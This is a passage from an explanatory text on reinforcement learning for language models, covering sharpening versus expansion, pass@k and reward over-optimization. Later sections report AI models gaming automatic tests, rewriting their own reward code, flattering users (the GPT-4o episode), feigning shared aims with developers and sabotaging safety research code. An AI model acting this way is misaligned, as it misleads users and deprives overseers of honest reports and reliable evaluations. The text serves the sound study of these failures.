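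A real language model behaved similarly at first. Tsilivis and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, but kept the worked solution for only 5% of them. RL quickly raised the model's accuracy to that of one fine-tuned on all the solutions. Accuracy then kept rising, and the later answers no longer resembled the fine-tuning examples. The researchers suspect that the model was by then drawing on its original pretraining data, which they did not control.

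### Adding reward early in pretraining

In the parity experiment, the researchers chose how many worked examples the network saw. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues at Harvard (2026) studied when ordinary pretraining has supplied enough in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*. They trained a language model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens and saved copies along the way. They then trained each copy in several ways. One version received only RL, using GRPO and a reward for the correct final answer. Others received SFT on worked solutions, or SFT followed by RL, the usual order.

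RL worked early in pretraining, after 4 billion tokens, whereas the usual rule for the best use of compute would give a model of this size about 20 billion. At 4 billion tokens, the model solved about 2% of GSM8K problems in a single attempt, even with eight worked examples in its prompt. RL raised this to about 18% with no examples. From 10 billion tokens onward, RL alone matched SFT followed by RL in single-attempt accuracy, and it beat SFT alone when SFT used one solution per problem.

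The 18% comes from a successful run. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, RL failed with some random seeds, the numbers that determine a run's random choices. One failed run on the 4-billion-token copy had almost the same training reward as a successful one, but its reward on held-out problems stayed at 10%, all of it for correct formatting. The researchers report the favorable seeds for these early copies, so their results show that RL can work after 4 billion tokens, but not that it works reliably.

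On MATH, whose competition problems are harder, RL still helped but remained behind SFT followed by RL at every stage of pretraining. A model with 4 billion parameters scored higher both before and after RL, but it gained no more from RL than the smaller model had. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning to the smaller model's pretraining made the gain from RL much larger and brought it level with SFT. The added text included about 900 million tokens of solutions to MATH-style problems. This fits the parity result, where the share of worked examples mattered more than the network's capacity.

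Sampling more answers per question did not make up for weaker pretraining. The researchers compared GRPO with 5 and with 64 answers per question on a related 1-billion-parameter model, including on questions that the model solved in at most 8 of 64 attempts. The model learned more from each question with 64 answers, but it reached similar accuracy with 5 and needed less compute.

### Forgetting under RL and SFT

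Bansal and colleagues also tested their models on six benchmarks unrelated to mathematics. SFT on mathematics lowered the average score by 4 to 8 percentage points, whether the model was trained on one solution per problem or about 23. RL left the scores essentially unchanged.

One likely reason is that RL trains on text the model wrote itself. Such text is already fairly probable under the model, so raising its probability requires little change to the model. A worked solution by another writer may contain wording and steps that are improbable under the model, and SFT changes the model until it predicts them.

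However, the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, was 40 times as high for SFT as for RL, and RL also had a small KL penalty. Some of the forgetting may therefore come from larger updates instead of from the use of examples. When the researchers averaged an RL update and an SFT update at every step, the models kept their general abilities as well as they did under RL alone, so training on worked solutions doesn't always cause forgetting. Of all the recipes with one solution per problem, this one also had the best results over 32 attempts, though it did worse on a single attempt.

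RL can also cause forgetting. In InstructGPT, PPO lowered reading and translation scores more than supervised training had. InstructGPT's reward came from a learned model and covered all kinds of requests, whereas Bansal and colleagues rewarded only correct answers to math problems. Their result supports the narrower claim that RL with small updates on checkable problems can leave unrelated abilities intact.

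### Counting solutions with pass@k

A higher score on one attempt can mean that a model has learned to solve new problems, or that it more reliably solves problems it could already solve sometimes. To tell these apart, researchers let the model try each problem k times and count the problem as solved if any attempt is correct. The chance of this is called pass@k. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

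pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, its pass@1 on that problem is 2% and its pass@32 is 1 − 0.98³², or about 48%. That is also the chance that a GRPO group of 32 answers contains at least one correct answer to reward. This overlap helps explain why, in the Harvard experiments, copies with a higher pass@k before RL also scored higher after it.

The formula applies to one problem at a time. For example, a model that always solves 2% of the problems and never solves the rest has an average pass@1 of 2%, but its pass@32 is also 2%.

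Sharpening means that training raises pass@1 but not pass@k at large k, and expansion means that it raises both. As an example of sharpening, suppose a test has two problems, A and B. Before RL, the model solves A in 30% of attempts and B in 1%. Afterwards, it solves A in 90% and never solves B.

| | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 15.5% | 51% | 86% |
| After RL | 45% | 50% | 50% |

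The trained model scores almost three times as high with one attempt, but the untrained model scores far higher with 128 because it still solves B occasionally. A comparison that stops at k = 4 attempts would not show this lead.

When k is large, a model can succeed by guessing. On a question with four options, a model that guesses at random has a pass@16 of 99%. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 16 random guesses include the right answer only 1.6% of the time, but 1,000 guesses include it 63% of the time. A correct final answer at very large k is therefore weak evidence that the model could solve the problem.

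By this measure, even a large improvement can be sharpening. Once Tsilivis and colleagues' network had learned to multiply 5-digit numbers from the worked examples, about a quarter of its sampled answers were correct, which gives a pass@32 of 99.99%. RL raised greedy accuracy from about 0 to 100% by making the network consistently produce the correct answers it could already sample.

### The case for sharpening

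Yue, Chen and colleagues made the best-known case for sharpening in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). Bansal and colleagues summarize this and similar work as finding that RL with verifiable rewards does not improve pass@k once k is large enough. If so, RL makes a model more efficient without enabling it to solve new problems.

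Others, such as Verma (2026), hold the same view on less evidence. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* has a chapter titled "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand" and describes Verma's own runs on one or a few GPUs. Runs of that size can show that sharpening happens, but they are weak evidence that longer training on more varied problems could not do more.

Bansal and colleagues found both outcomes with the same pretrained model. When they ran SFT before RL, as is usual, SFT raised pass@32 on GSM8K substantially, and RL then raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. When they applied RL directly to the pretrained model, both measures rose. They conclude that sharpening comes from the SFT stage, because the model has already trained on solutions to the same problems and has little left to discover during RL.

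Their own results make this conclusion look too strong. From 10 billion tokens onward, RL alone reached about the same pass@32 as SFT followed by RL, but in the second case SFT had already produced the increase. With about 23 solutions per problem, SFT alone achieved a higher pass@32 than RL did, so varied examples widened the model's range more than reward did. One failed RL run with no SFT beforehand also lowered pass@32.

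The tests also used only single-answer problems and small models whose pretraining was unusually heavy in mathematics. They went no further than k = 32, so the untrained model might still catch up at k = 1,000. The line between pretraining and SFT is also not always clear, because modern pretraining collections contain many worked solutions. A model trained on enough of them may behave as if it had been through SFT.

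### Sharpening without correct answers

If RL only sharpens, making a model favor its own most probable answers should work about as well, even if no one checks whether they are correct. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, tested this by running the same RL program with two rewards, a task reward for correct answers and the log-probability of the answer under the original model. The second reward gives the model no new information about mathematics. They call training on it distribution sharpening, and "sharpening" here refers to what the program optimizes, regardless of the effect on pass@k.

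The table gives pass@1 and then pass@16, in percent. The Llama and Qwen2.5 models have 3 billion parameters, and the Qwen3 model has 4 billion. Math-500 has 500 problems, and the AIME and HMMT competitions have 30 each.

| Model and test | Original | Log-probability reward, best point | Log-probability reward, end of run | Task reward, end of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Math-500 | 38.2 / 76.3 | 40.9 / 79.5 | 1.9 / 2.7 | 51.5 / 76.9 |
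| Qwen2.5, Math-500 | 58.3 / 87.5 | 63.5 / 88.9 | 19.6 / 26.3 | 66.9 / 87.9 |
| Qwen3, AIME 2024 | 29.5 / 45.6 | 35.4 / 60.0 | 12.0 / 23.3 | 40.9 / 66.7 |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 27.6 / 40.0 | 28.5 / 53.3 | 19.9 / 25.6 | 32.2 / 52.2 |
| Qwen3, HMMT 2025 | 9.4 / 21.1 | 13.6 / 30.0 | 4.9 / 10.0 | 16.6 / 32.2 |

Training on log-probability helped at first and then ruined the models. Every token adds a negative number to an answer's log-probability, so short answers score best, and the models learned to write less and less. The reward kept rising while accuracy fell, so the RL program was working correctly. When the researchers trained on answers of fixed length, the collapse largely disappeared, and Llama ended its run at 44.5% on Math-500 instead of 1.9%.

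The task reward gave stable training and a higher pass@1 than either log-probability column on every test. Mittal and colleagues conclude that the benefits of RL go beyond sharpening, especially on hard problems. This is convincing for pass@1, although beam search, which uses no reward, did better with Qwen2.5 on the easier test, Math-500. Beam search looks for the most probable answer by following several candidates at once. It scored 69.2% with Qwen2.5, compared with 66.9% for the task reward, but 44.8% with Llama, compared with 51.5%.

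The pass@16 results support their case less well. On Math-500, the task reward raised pass@16 by less than 1 point for both models, which looks like sharpening. On AIME 2024 it raised pass@16 by 21 points, which looks like expansion. But the log-probability reward, at its best point, produced 14 of those points without any information about correct answers, and on AIME 2025 it did slightly better than the task reward. Much of the increase therefore cannot be due to knowledge from the task reward. Both kinds of training may have raised the score by helping the model finish more answers within the length limit, which was 4,096 tokens in training. The tests are also small, so a rise of 21 points on AIME is only about six problems.

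### Tasks that involve searching

In a mathematics problem, the model has all the information it needs at the start. In an interactive task, it acts, sees the result and acts again, so a better policy can also find information that the original model would have missed. *KARL* (2026), a report by the data company Databricks on its own system, describes RL for a task of this kind, in which the model GLM 4.5 Air answers questions by repeatedly querying a collection of documents, sometimes for more than 100 steps.

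In one test, models wrote reports on 65 biomedical questions. Because a report can be partly right, the measure was max@k, the best score among k attempts. Three rounds of RL raised max@k at every k up to 16. The trained model's average score on one attempt matched the original model's best of eight, and its best of two exceeded the original's best of 16. If RL had only sharpened the original model, the two models' scores would have been close at k = 16.

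In another test, on questions that ask for a single name or fact, the researchers gave the original model 16 attempts at each candidate training question and trained only on those it solved sometimes but not always. Afterwards, the model solved 37.2% of the previously unsolved questions at least once in 16 attempts. *KARL* presents this as direct evidence that RL expands what a model can do.

Some of that change is probably luck. If the original model solves a question 2% of the time, it fails all 16 attempts 72% of the time, and the question counts as unsolved. Another 16 attempts by the same model would solve it 28% of the time with no training. The comparison doesn't include a second set of attempts by the original model, which would have shown how large this effect was. The max@k result is better evidence because it covers every question in the test, although 65 questions and 16 attempts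 are not many.

Databricks also trained a model by SFT on the output of models that were expert at each task. Combining several attempts raised this model's score from 69.1 to 75.3 on the tasks it had trained on, but only from 59.4 to 59.6 on other tasks. Combining attempts helped the model trained with RL on both sets of tasks. On the questions with single answers, the final RL model also found 37% more distinct documents than the original, which often repeated similar searches. RL may therefore have expanded what the system could answer mainly by improving how it searched for documents containing the facts it lacked.

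### Giving rare solutions more weight

Sharpening may also depend on which quantity RL maximizes. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that training with an ordinary reward for correct answers maximizes average pass@1 and gives no extra credit for solving a problem the model almost always fails. The paper proposes maximizing ln p instead, where p is the model's chance of answering correctly. This is the pretraining loss with its sign reversed, applied to the probability of a correct answer.

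The two objectives give different weights to hard problems. The gradient of ln p is ∇p / p, so a problem that the model solves 1% of the time counts 100 times as much as under the ordinary objective, and one that it solves half the time counts twice as much. The logarithm also has an expansion in terms of repeated failure:

ln p = −(1 − p) − (1 − p)²/2 − (1 − p)³/3 − …

Here (1 − p)^k is the chance that k attempts all fail, which equals 1 − pass@k. Maximizing ln p therefore maximizes a weighted sum of pass@1, pass@2, pass@3 and so on, where pass@k has weight 1/k. Ordinary RL maximizes only the first term, pass@1.

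The method, called MaxRL, changes one line of a GRPO program, replacing the standard deviation in the advantage with the group's average reward. If one answer out of eight is correct, its advantage is +7 instead of about +2.65. If four are correct, each has an advantage of +1 under both methods. Sampling more answers per problem adds more terms of the expansion to the objective, which improves the objective as well as reducing noise.

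In the paper's tests, MaxRL did at least as well as GRPO in every setting. On mathematics, it made repeated sampling up to 20 times as efficient when a perfect checker picked out the correct answers. This suggests that some of the sharpening seen with GRPO comes from its objective and can be avoided. But a model trained with MaxRL still learns nothing from a problem if all its sampled answers are wrong, so the method helps it keep and strengthen rare solutions rather than find new ones.

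### Elicitation and creation

In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, a position paper without experiments, Li and Liu (2026) try to say when each outcome is possible. They start from the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty, which they relate to free energy, a quantity in physics that balances energy against disorder. The formula multiplies probabilities by an exponential of the reward, so a small change in the reward or in β can suddenly make a rare answer more likely than a common one, even though the model could already produce both.

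A language model gives almost every text some probability, so Li and Liu ask what it can produce within a realistic budget of samples and training. They call this set its accessible support. Training that makes answers within the set more common is elicitation, and training that enlarges the set is creation. They distinguish four cases:

- The model already produces the behavior reliably, and training makes it consistent. Answering in a required format is often like this.
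- The behavior is rare but appears among many samples. RL can make it common, and the benchmark gain may be large, but this is still elicitation.
- The behavior requires a long series of unlikely steps, so ordinary sampling almost never completes it. Li and Liu think that reaching it takes search, tools or rewards for intermediate steps in addition to a final reward.
- The model gives the behavior no probability, so reward has nothing to strengthen. The model needs new data or further pretraining.

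The parity network fits the second case, since it wrote correct long answers a quarter of the time. *KARL* is closer to the third, because its model used a search tool over many steps. SFT on solutions from a stronger model can create a capability, and RL that stays close to the base model may only elicit one, so the choice between SFT and RL doesn't determine the case. Li and Liu say that a fair comparison should test RL against SFT on samples that a checker has already selected, because ordinary demonstrations may lack the rare successes that RL uses.

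They may underestimate what a final reward can do when the training problems vary in difficulty. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, independently of the others. It then succeeds about once in a million attempts, so training would rarely produce a success to reward. On easier problems with three such steps, it succeeds about once in eight attempts. If RL on these raises the success rate of each step to 90%, and the skill carries over, the model solves the 20-step problem 12% of the time, even though training has only made it more reliable at the individual steps.

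What counts as accessible support also depends on how many samples are drawn, and Li and Liu acknowledge that there is no single way to measure it. Someone who asks a question once will almost never see a solution that appears once in 1,000 samples. A training run like R1-Zero's draws more than 5 million samples, so solutions that rare appear often enough for RL to make them more likely. The user would then think the model had gained a new ability, but a researcher who had sampled the base model 10,000 times would know that it could already produce the solution and had become more reliable.

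## Unwanted effects of optimizing a reward

Training on a reward makes high-scoring text more likely, whatever the reason for the score. A reward model only estimates human judgment, so a language model trained on it for long enough starts to produce text that the reward model scores too highly. Researchers call this over-optimization. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes such a run as looking healthy because the training reward keeps climbing, while results on separate tests peak and then decline. The answers become long and confident without being more helpful, or repeat rare tokens that happen to score highly.

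### A stand-in for human judgment

Measuring over-optimization directly would require human judgments at many points in many runs, which is too expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT. The researchers used it to score 100,000 pairs of answers and labeled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the better one. They then trained smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labeled pairs and kept the rest for testing.

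They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO without a KL penalty, and recorded both scores. The proxy score is what a developer would see during training, and the gold score represents true quality. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed these formulas:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

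RL: gold score = d × (a − b × ln d)

The constant a sets how fast the score rises, and b sets how soon it starts to fall. Their values depend on the method and the proxy. Both formulas give the starting policy a score of zero.

Setting the derivative to zero shows that the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at d = exp(a/b − 1) for RL. For example, if a is 1 and b is 0.2, best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5, or a KL of 6.25 nats, with a gold score of 1.25. Reaching that peak takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. The gold score returns to zero at 25 nats, but getting that far would take about 200 billion samples per prompt, so best-of-n avoids the worst of the decline in practice. RL has no such limit, because each update starts from the policy that the last one produced. Without a penalty, the KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

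Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, or about 6 nats. When they then tested it at n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, it predicted the result accurately. The RL formula cannot be right very close to the starting policy, because its slope there is infinite. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, although the score rose roughly in proportion to d at larger distances. The closed-form optimum predicts the same growth for rewards that follow a bell curve.

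### Why the gold score falls

Some of the gap between the two scores comes from selecting for noise. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both follow bell curves, and both have the same variance. A text that the proxy scores 2 points above average is then, on average, only 1 point above average in gold score, and the other point is luck. More generally, the real share of a proxy gain is

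Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

Because this share is constant, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but never fall, so something else must cause the decline.

Gao and colleagues attribute most overoptimization to text unlike anything in the proxy reward model's training data. If longer answers are always better in that data, the proxy may learn to reward length without limit, and the language model will keep adding words after they have stopped helping. OpenAI had seen reward-trained models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

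This happened less with larger proxies. In the RL runs, a single value of the coefficient *a* fitted all the proxy sizes, so a larger proxy helped only by making *b* smaller. Training the proxy on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over the same comparisons did no better than one, while four times as many comparisons did much better. Policy size barely changed the KL at which the gold score peaked. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a higher score.

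The KL penalty was less useful than the theory suggests. When policies had moved the same KL distance from the starting model, the penalty raised the proxy score but left the gold score unchanged, whatever its strength, so its effect was much like stopping the run early. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reaches the same practical conclusion. However, Gao and colleagues warn that their result may depend on the training settings, and PPO already limits each update without an explicit penalty. If the result holds, a developer who uses a penalty still needs some outside measure of quality to decide how far the policy should move.

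KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing methods. RL produced a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, partly because a policy can change in ways that affect neither the proxy score nor the gold score. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked similar, though RL reached a higher peak.

New labels should help more than a penalty. Suppose a developer covers the distance d in k equal rounds and fits a new reward model before each. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, the RL formula becomes

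gold score = d × (a − b × ln d + b × ln k)

The last term is the benefit of retraining. These assumptions imply that every round of retraining gains the same amount, which seems too optimistic. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites work by Wolf and colleagues in which retraining slowed over-optimization, but the gains shrank with each round.

The main weakness of the 2022 experiment is that it used a gold reward model in place of human labelers. The gold model had the same architecture as the proxies, so they may share errors that people don't make. The experiment also left out the difference between what labelers choose and what developers want, which led GPT-2 to copy its summaries from the source text in 2019.

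### How far a given number of comparisons can go

DPO also over-optimizes, even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) trained models with DPO and similar methods and measured how often GPT-4 preferred their answers to human-written ones. The RL formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Correcting for length in the training objective changed the win rates but did not stop their decline, and may have made it worse. So length is at most one of the features that a policy can exploit.

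Gao and colleagues had found no simple rule for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simplified model. Each possible answer has a quality drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all answers suits any given prompt. A set of M comparisons covers at most 2M answers. The comparisons carry no information about any other answer, so choosing one of those gives average quality. The best a policy can do is to pick the best of the roughly 2pM suitable answers that the comparisons cover. Combined with the limit from a KL budget K, this gives

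average gain ≤ σ × √( 2 × min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

If every answer suits every prompt (p = 1), 600 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.8σ and 300,000 allow 5.2σ, so 500 times as much labeling raises the maximum gain by 37%. The formula also suggests not setting the KL budget much above ln(pM), since doing so brings no further gain and risks over-optimization. Because of the logarithm, doubling the useful budget requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons.

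To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model and trained Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its choices. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 samples on 128 unseen prompts. With the smallest proxy, the predicted curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80% for a curve in √M and 57% for a straight line in M. However, a plain logarithm explained 99.0% and was statistically indistinguishable from the predicted curve. With the two larger proxies and noise-free labels, a statistical test favored the predicted curve over the plain logarithm.

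The slow growth is therefore well supported, but the exact formula is less so. Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding prompts with 300 comparisons each, so their results don't show what more comparisons on the same prompts would do. They also used the gold score to find the best n, which a developer can't do. They reweighted existing samples to imitate the optimum of KL-penalized RL instead of training policies, and left tests with real policies and human preferences to later work.

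### Flattery

The gold score in these experiments was correct by definition, but human approval isn't, because people can like an answer that does them no good. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one such case, an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, released on April 24 and 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI adjusted the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

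OpenAI trains its chat models on a weighted combination of rewards for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. An update to ChatGPT added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Combining two reward signals can make a model more flattering even if neither signal is faulty. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give them 0 and 1.0. If the ratings count for 20% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 0.80 to 0.68. At 30%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.70, and training will make flattery more common.

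OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. The model did well on automatic evaluations, but none of the ones OpenAI used to decide on a release measured flattery. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. The trial relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had supplied a reward in training, so it was poorly suited to catching a model that had learned to please users.

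OpenAI's account is limited as evidence. The company calls it an early assessment, and the update changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations. OpenAI gives no results from a version without the thumbs reward, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from it. In its first statement, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". This fits the example above, since a user rates an answer right after reading it, before any bad advice has had time to do harm.

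### Variety and calibration

Reward can also narrow what a model writes, even when the reward is sound. The theory predicts this, and an early sign was the reward-trained GPT-2 that made its characters smile in nearly every happy scene. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared supervised and reward-trained models on summaries and instructions. The reward-trained models did better on unfamiliar inputs, but their answers to any one prompt were much more alike. Some researchers see a related loss after RL on mathematics, where pass@k falls.

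Like RL, supervised training on a selected set of good answers can evidently reduce the variety of a model's outputs. In a well-known example from 2022, users noticed that OpenAI's text-davinci-002 chose 97 far too often when asked for a random number, and some wrongly blamed RLHF. OpenAI's documentation later showed that the model had gone through only supervised training, on human demonstrations and on model outputs that people had rated highly.

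Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, can suffer too. Cross-entropy encourages a close match, but a reward for correct answers does not. Suppose the answer to a kind of question is A 70% of the time and B 30%, and nothing in the question shows which. A policy that chooses A with probability 0.7 is right 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while one that always chooses A is right 70% of the time. The reward therefore pushes the probability of A towards 1, although the evidence for A hasn't changed.

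OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that the average gap between GPT-4's confidence and its accuracy on part of a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects grew from 0.007 after pretraining to 0.074 after further training. The further training included supervised stages as well as RLHF, so the figures don't isolate the reward's effect.

Much of this damage may be easy to reverse. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that an RLHF model seemed badly calibrated but became fairly well calibrated at a temperature of 2.5. With two options, this lowers a probability of 99% to about 86%. If changing one setting corrects most of the calibration errors, the model still ranks its answers sensibly and has only become overconfident.

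### Cheating on automatic checks

A program that checks answers can't be swayed by flattery as a human rater can, but it checks only what its programmers thought of. On programming tasks, for example, a model can sometimes make the tests pass without writing working code.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published in November 2025, examines what else a model learns when such cheating is rewarded. The researchers gave a pretrained model general knowledge of ways to cheat, through extra training documents or the prompt. They then selected programming tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating, and trained the model on them with RL.

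As expected, the model learned to cheat. It also began to misbehave in situations where it had no test to pass. It cooperated with malicious users, and it pretended to share its developers' aims while reasoning about different ones. When the researchers had it work on code for their own safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. Ordinary RLHF on chat-style prompts made it behave well in chat, but the misbehavior persisted in longer tasks where the model acted on its own.

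The wider misbehavior was reduced by preventing the cheating, by making the safety training more varied, or by telling the model during RL that the shortcuts were acceptable for these tasks. With that instruction, the model cheated as much as before, but most of the wider misbehavior disappeared. The researchers had told the model about the shortcuts and picked tasks that allowed them, so the experiment shows that cheating can lead to other misconduct but gives little evidence of how often this happens in ordinary training.

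Cheating also makes a model's abilities hard to measure. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR reports a time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. It counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy, and it detected more of this in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The result depends almost entirely on how one scores those attempts:

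| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the attempts in which the model cheated removes all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative. Counting those attempts as failures may underrate the model, because it might have been able to solve the tasks without cheating. METR judged that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark results from OpenAI.

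METR's report does not show that reward caused the cheating. It does not compare versions of the model trained differently, and METR believes that the prompts and the wording of the tasks also affect how often the model cheats. METR was somewhat reassured by how open the misbehavior was, since OpenAI had detected incidents through its monitoring and reported them. METR would worry more if a future model misbehaved much less, because training might have taught that model to avoid detection. OpenAI had avoided training on the model's written reasoning so that the model would not learn to hide its intentions there. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's report before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

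### Whether reward gives a predictor goals

A language model trained only to predict web text can continue a chess game, a confession or a recipe without trying to achieve anything in the world. Researchers have disagreed since the first large language models about whether training with reward changes that.

*How I'm thinking about GPT-N* attributes to the AI researcher Connor Leahy an early worry that a large enough language model could give a simple RL agent a detailed model of the world, so that the agent would quickly learn to do dangerous things. The essay presents this as a serious concern but expresses doubt that transformers can do much more than interpolate between their training examples. It cites GPT-3's score of only 35% on high-school and early-college physics questions, where guessing gives 25%. Newer models have removed the basis for that doubt. R1-Zero, for example, did well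 on graduate-level science questions.

R1-Zero also supports the first half of Leahy's argument. Its reward carried very little information compared with its pretraining data, yet it made the model strong at competition mathematics, because the model had already learned most of its mathematics by predicting text. Unlike in Leahy's picture, the predictor and the learner are the same network. R1-Zero was rewarded for solving mathematics problems, so it is evidence of fast learning but not of dangerous goals.

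A more reassuring view is based on the Bayesian reading of KL-penalized RL. Korbak and colleagues showed that the optimal policy is the pretrained model updated on evidence about its text. *Conditioning Predictive Models* builds on this to suggest that a model trained this way would still be a predictor, much like one with a long and informative prompt. It would write what the base model expects to find in a document that scores well.

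The Bayesian view describes the optimal policy, but training often stops before reaching it. Many recipes for reasoning models also drop the KL penalty. This may matter less than it seems, because Gao and colleagues found that runs with and without the penalty had the same gold score at the same KL. But policies with the same average score can produce very different text, so this result doesn't show that a run without the penalty ends near the Bayesian posterior.

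A predictor could also have goals. WebText contains a lot of writing by people who plan and persuade, and a good predictor has to reproduce their planning to continue what they wrote. A commenter on a forum post by gwern (Branwen's pen name) argues that a pretrained model is already somewhat goal-directed for this reason. Training on prediction limits this, since the model has to cover every kind of text, including aimless text. On this account, repeatedly reinforcing the model's own samples improves quality but reduces that coverage, and goal-directed text becomes a larger share of what remains. The measurements above confirm the loss of variety, but they don't test whether the remaining text is more goal-directed.

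Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, asks whether a system trained on reward will come to pursue reward as a goal. He defines a reward optimizer as a system that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward, and argues that methods such as REINFORCE and PPO don't generally produce one. Reward is a number that the training program uses to strengthen whatever computations led to the rewarded action. If someone presses a button each time a robot puts trash in a can, training strengthens the computations the robot uses to recognize and move trash. It strengthens computations about the button only if they were already contributing to the robot's decisions.

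Turner rejects the usual reply that training selects for high reward and so must end with a system that seeks it, pointing out that evolution selected for the spread of genes, yet people mostly care about other things. Selecting for reward selects equally for everything that goes along with it. If the rewarded goal is always the only red object in sight, for example, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. The theorems guaranteeing that RL finds the policy with the most reward assume that the system tries every action, which no real system does. Turner adds that a robot that cared about trash would have a reason not to press the button, because pressing it would teach the robot to care about something else.

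Branwen disagrees with Turner. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question that asks for proofs or experiments, he holds that reward is the target for a broad range of RL algorithms. The disagreement is partly about which algorithms are meant. Best-of-n, for example, searches for the text with the highest score, so the model and selector together optimize the reward, even though the model itself has not changed. Turner's argument concerns policies that learned from rewards but no longer receive any when people use them.

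Turner notes that he had not yet analyzed RL that starts from a pretrained language model. His robot knows nothing about the button at first, so it has no thoughts about the button for training to strengthen. The gap is important because a language model has been trained on text about rewards, graders and test suites before its RL begins. If it reasons about how a grader will judge its answer, and the answer scores well, training strengthens that reasoning too.

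Cheating by recent models is weaker evidence against Turner than it seems, because a learned habit of making tests pass would produce the same behavior without any interest in reward. This applies even to GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR observed reasoning about the evaluation environment, although a model that obtains a pass without doing the task seems to fit Turner's definition of a reward optimizer. A better test is to give a model the chance to alter the reward itself. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Anthropic trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game, then gave them access to the code that computed their own reward. The models rewrote that code in fewer than 1% of trials. Turner would expect this result, although a rate above zero shows that training can sometimes produce such behavior without ever rewarding it directly.

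In Anthropic's 2025 study, the model cheated about as much and collected similar rewards on the same tasks whether or not it was told that shortcuts were acceptable, yet it behaved very differently outside those tasks. The amount of reward therefore can't explain the difference. Turner's account allows for this, because the instruction changes which computations lead to the cheating and so which ones training strengthens. The conditioning view explains why the effect spreads so far. In the pretraining data, people who cheat against instructions are more likely to be dishonest in other ways than people who take permitted shortcuts.

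## Putting reward into pretraining itself

Every successful experiment so far began with a network that could already predict text, even when researchers started RL after only 4 billion tokens of pretraining. Richard Sutton objects to this order because he thinks prediction gives a model no foundation for learning from reward, and a group at MIT and Harvard argues that pretraining teaches shallow habits that later RL cannot undo. Other researchers have changed pretraining by attaching rewards to the training text or by rewarding the model for good predictions. Most of these experiments still start from a pretrained model, so they don't test what the critics propose.

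### Sutton's objection

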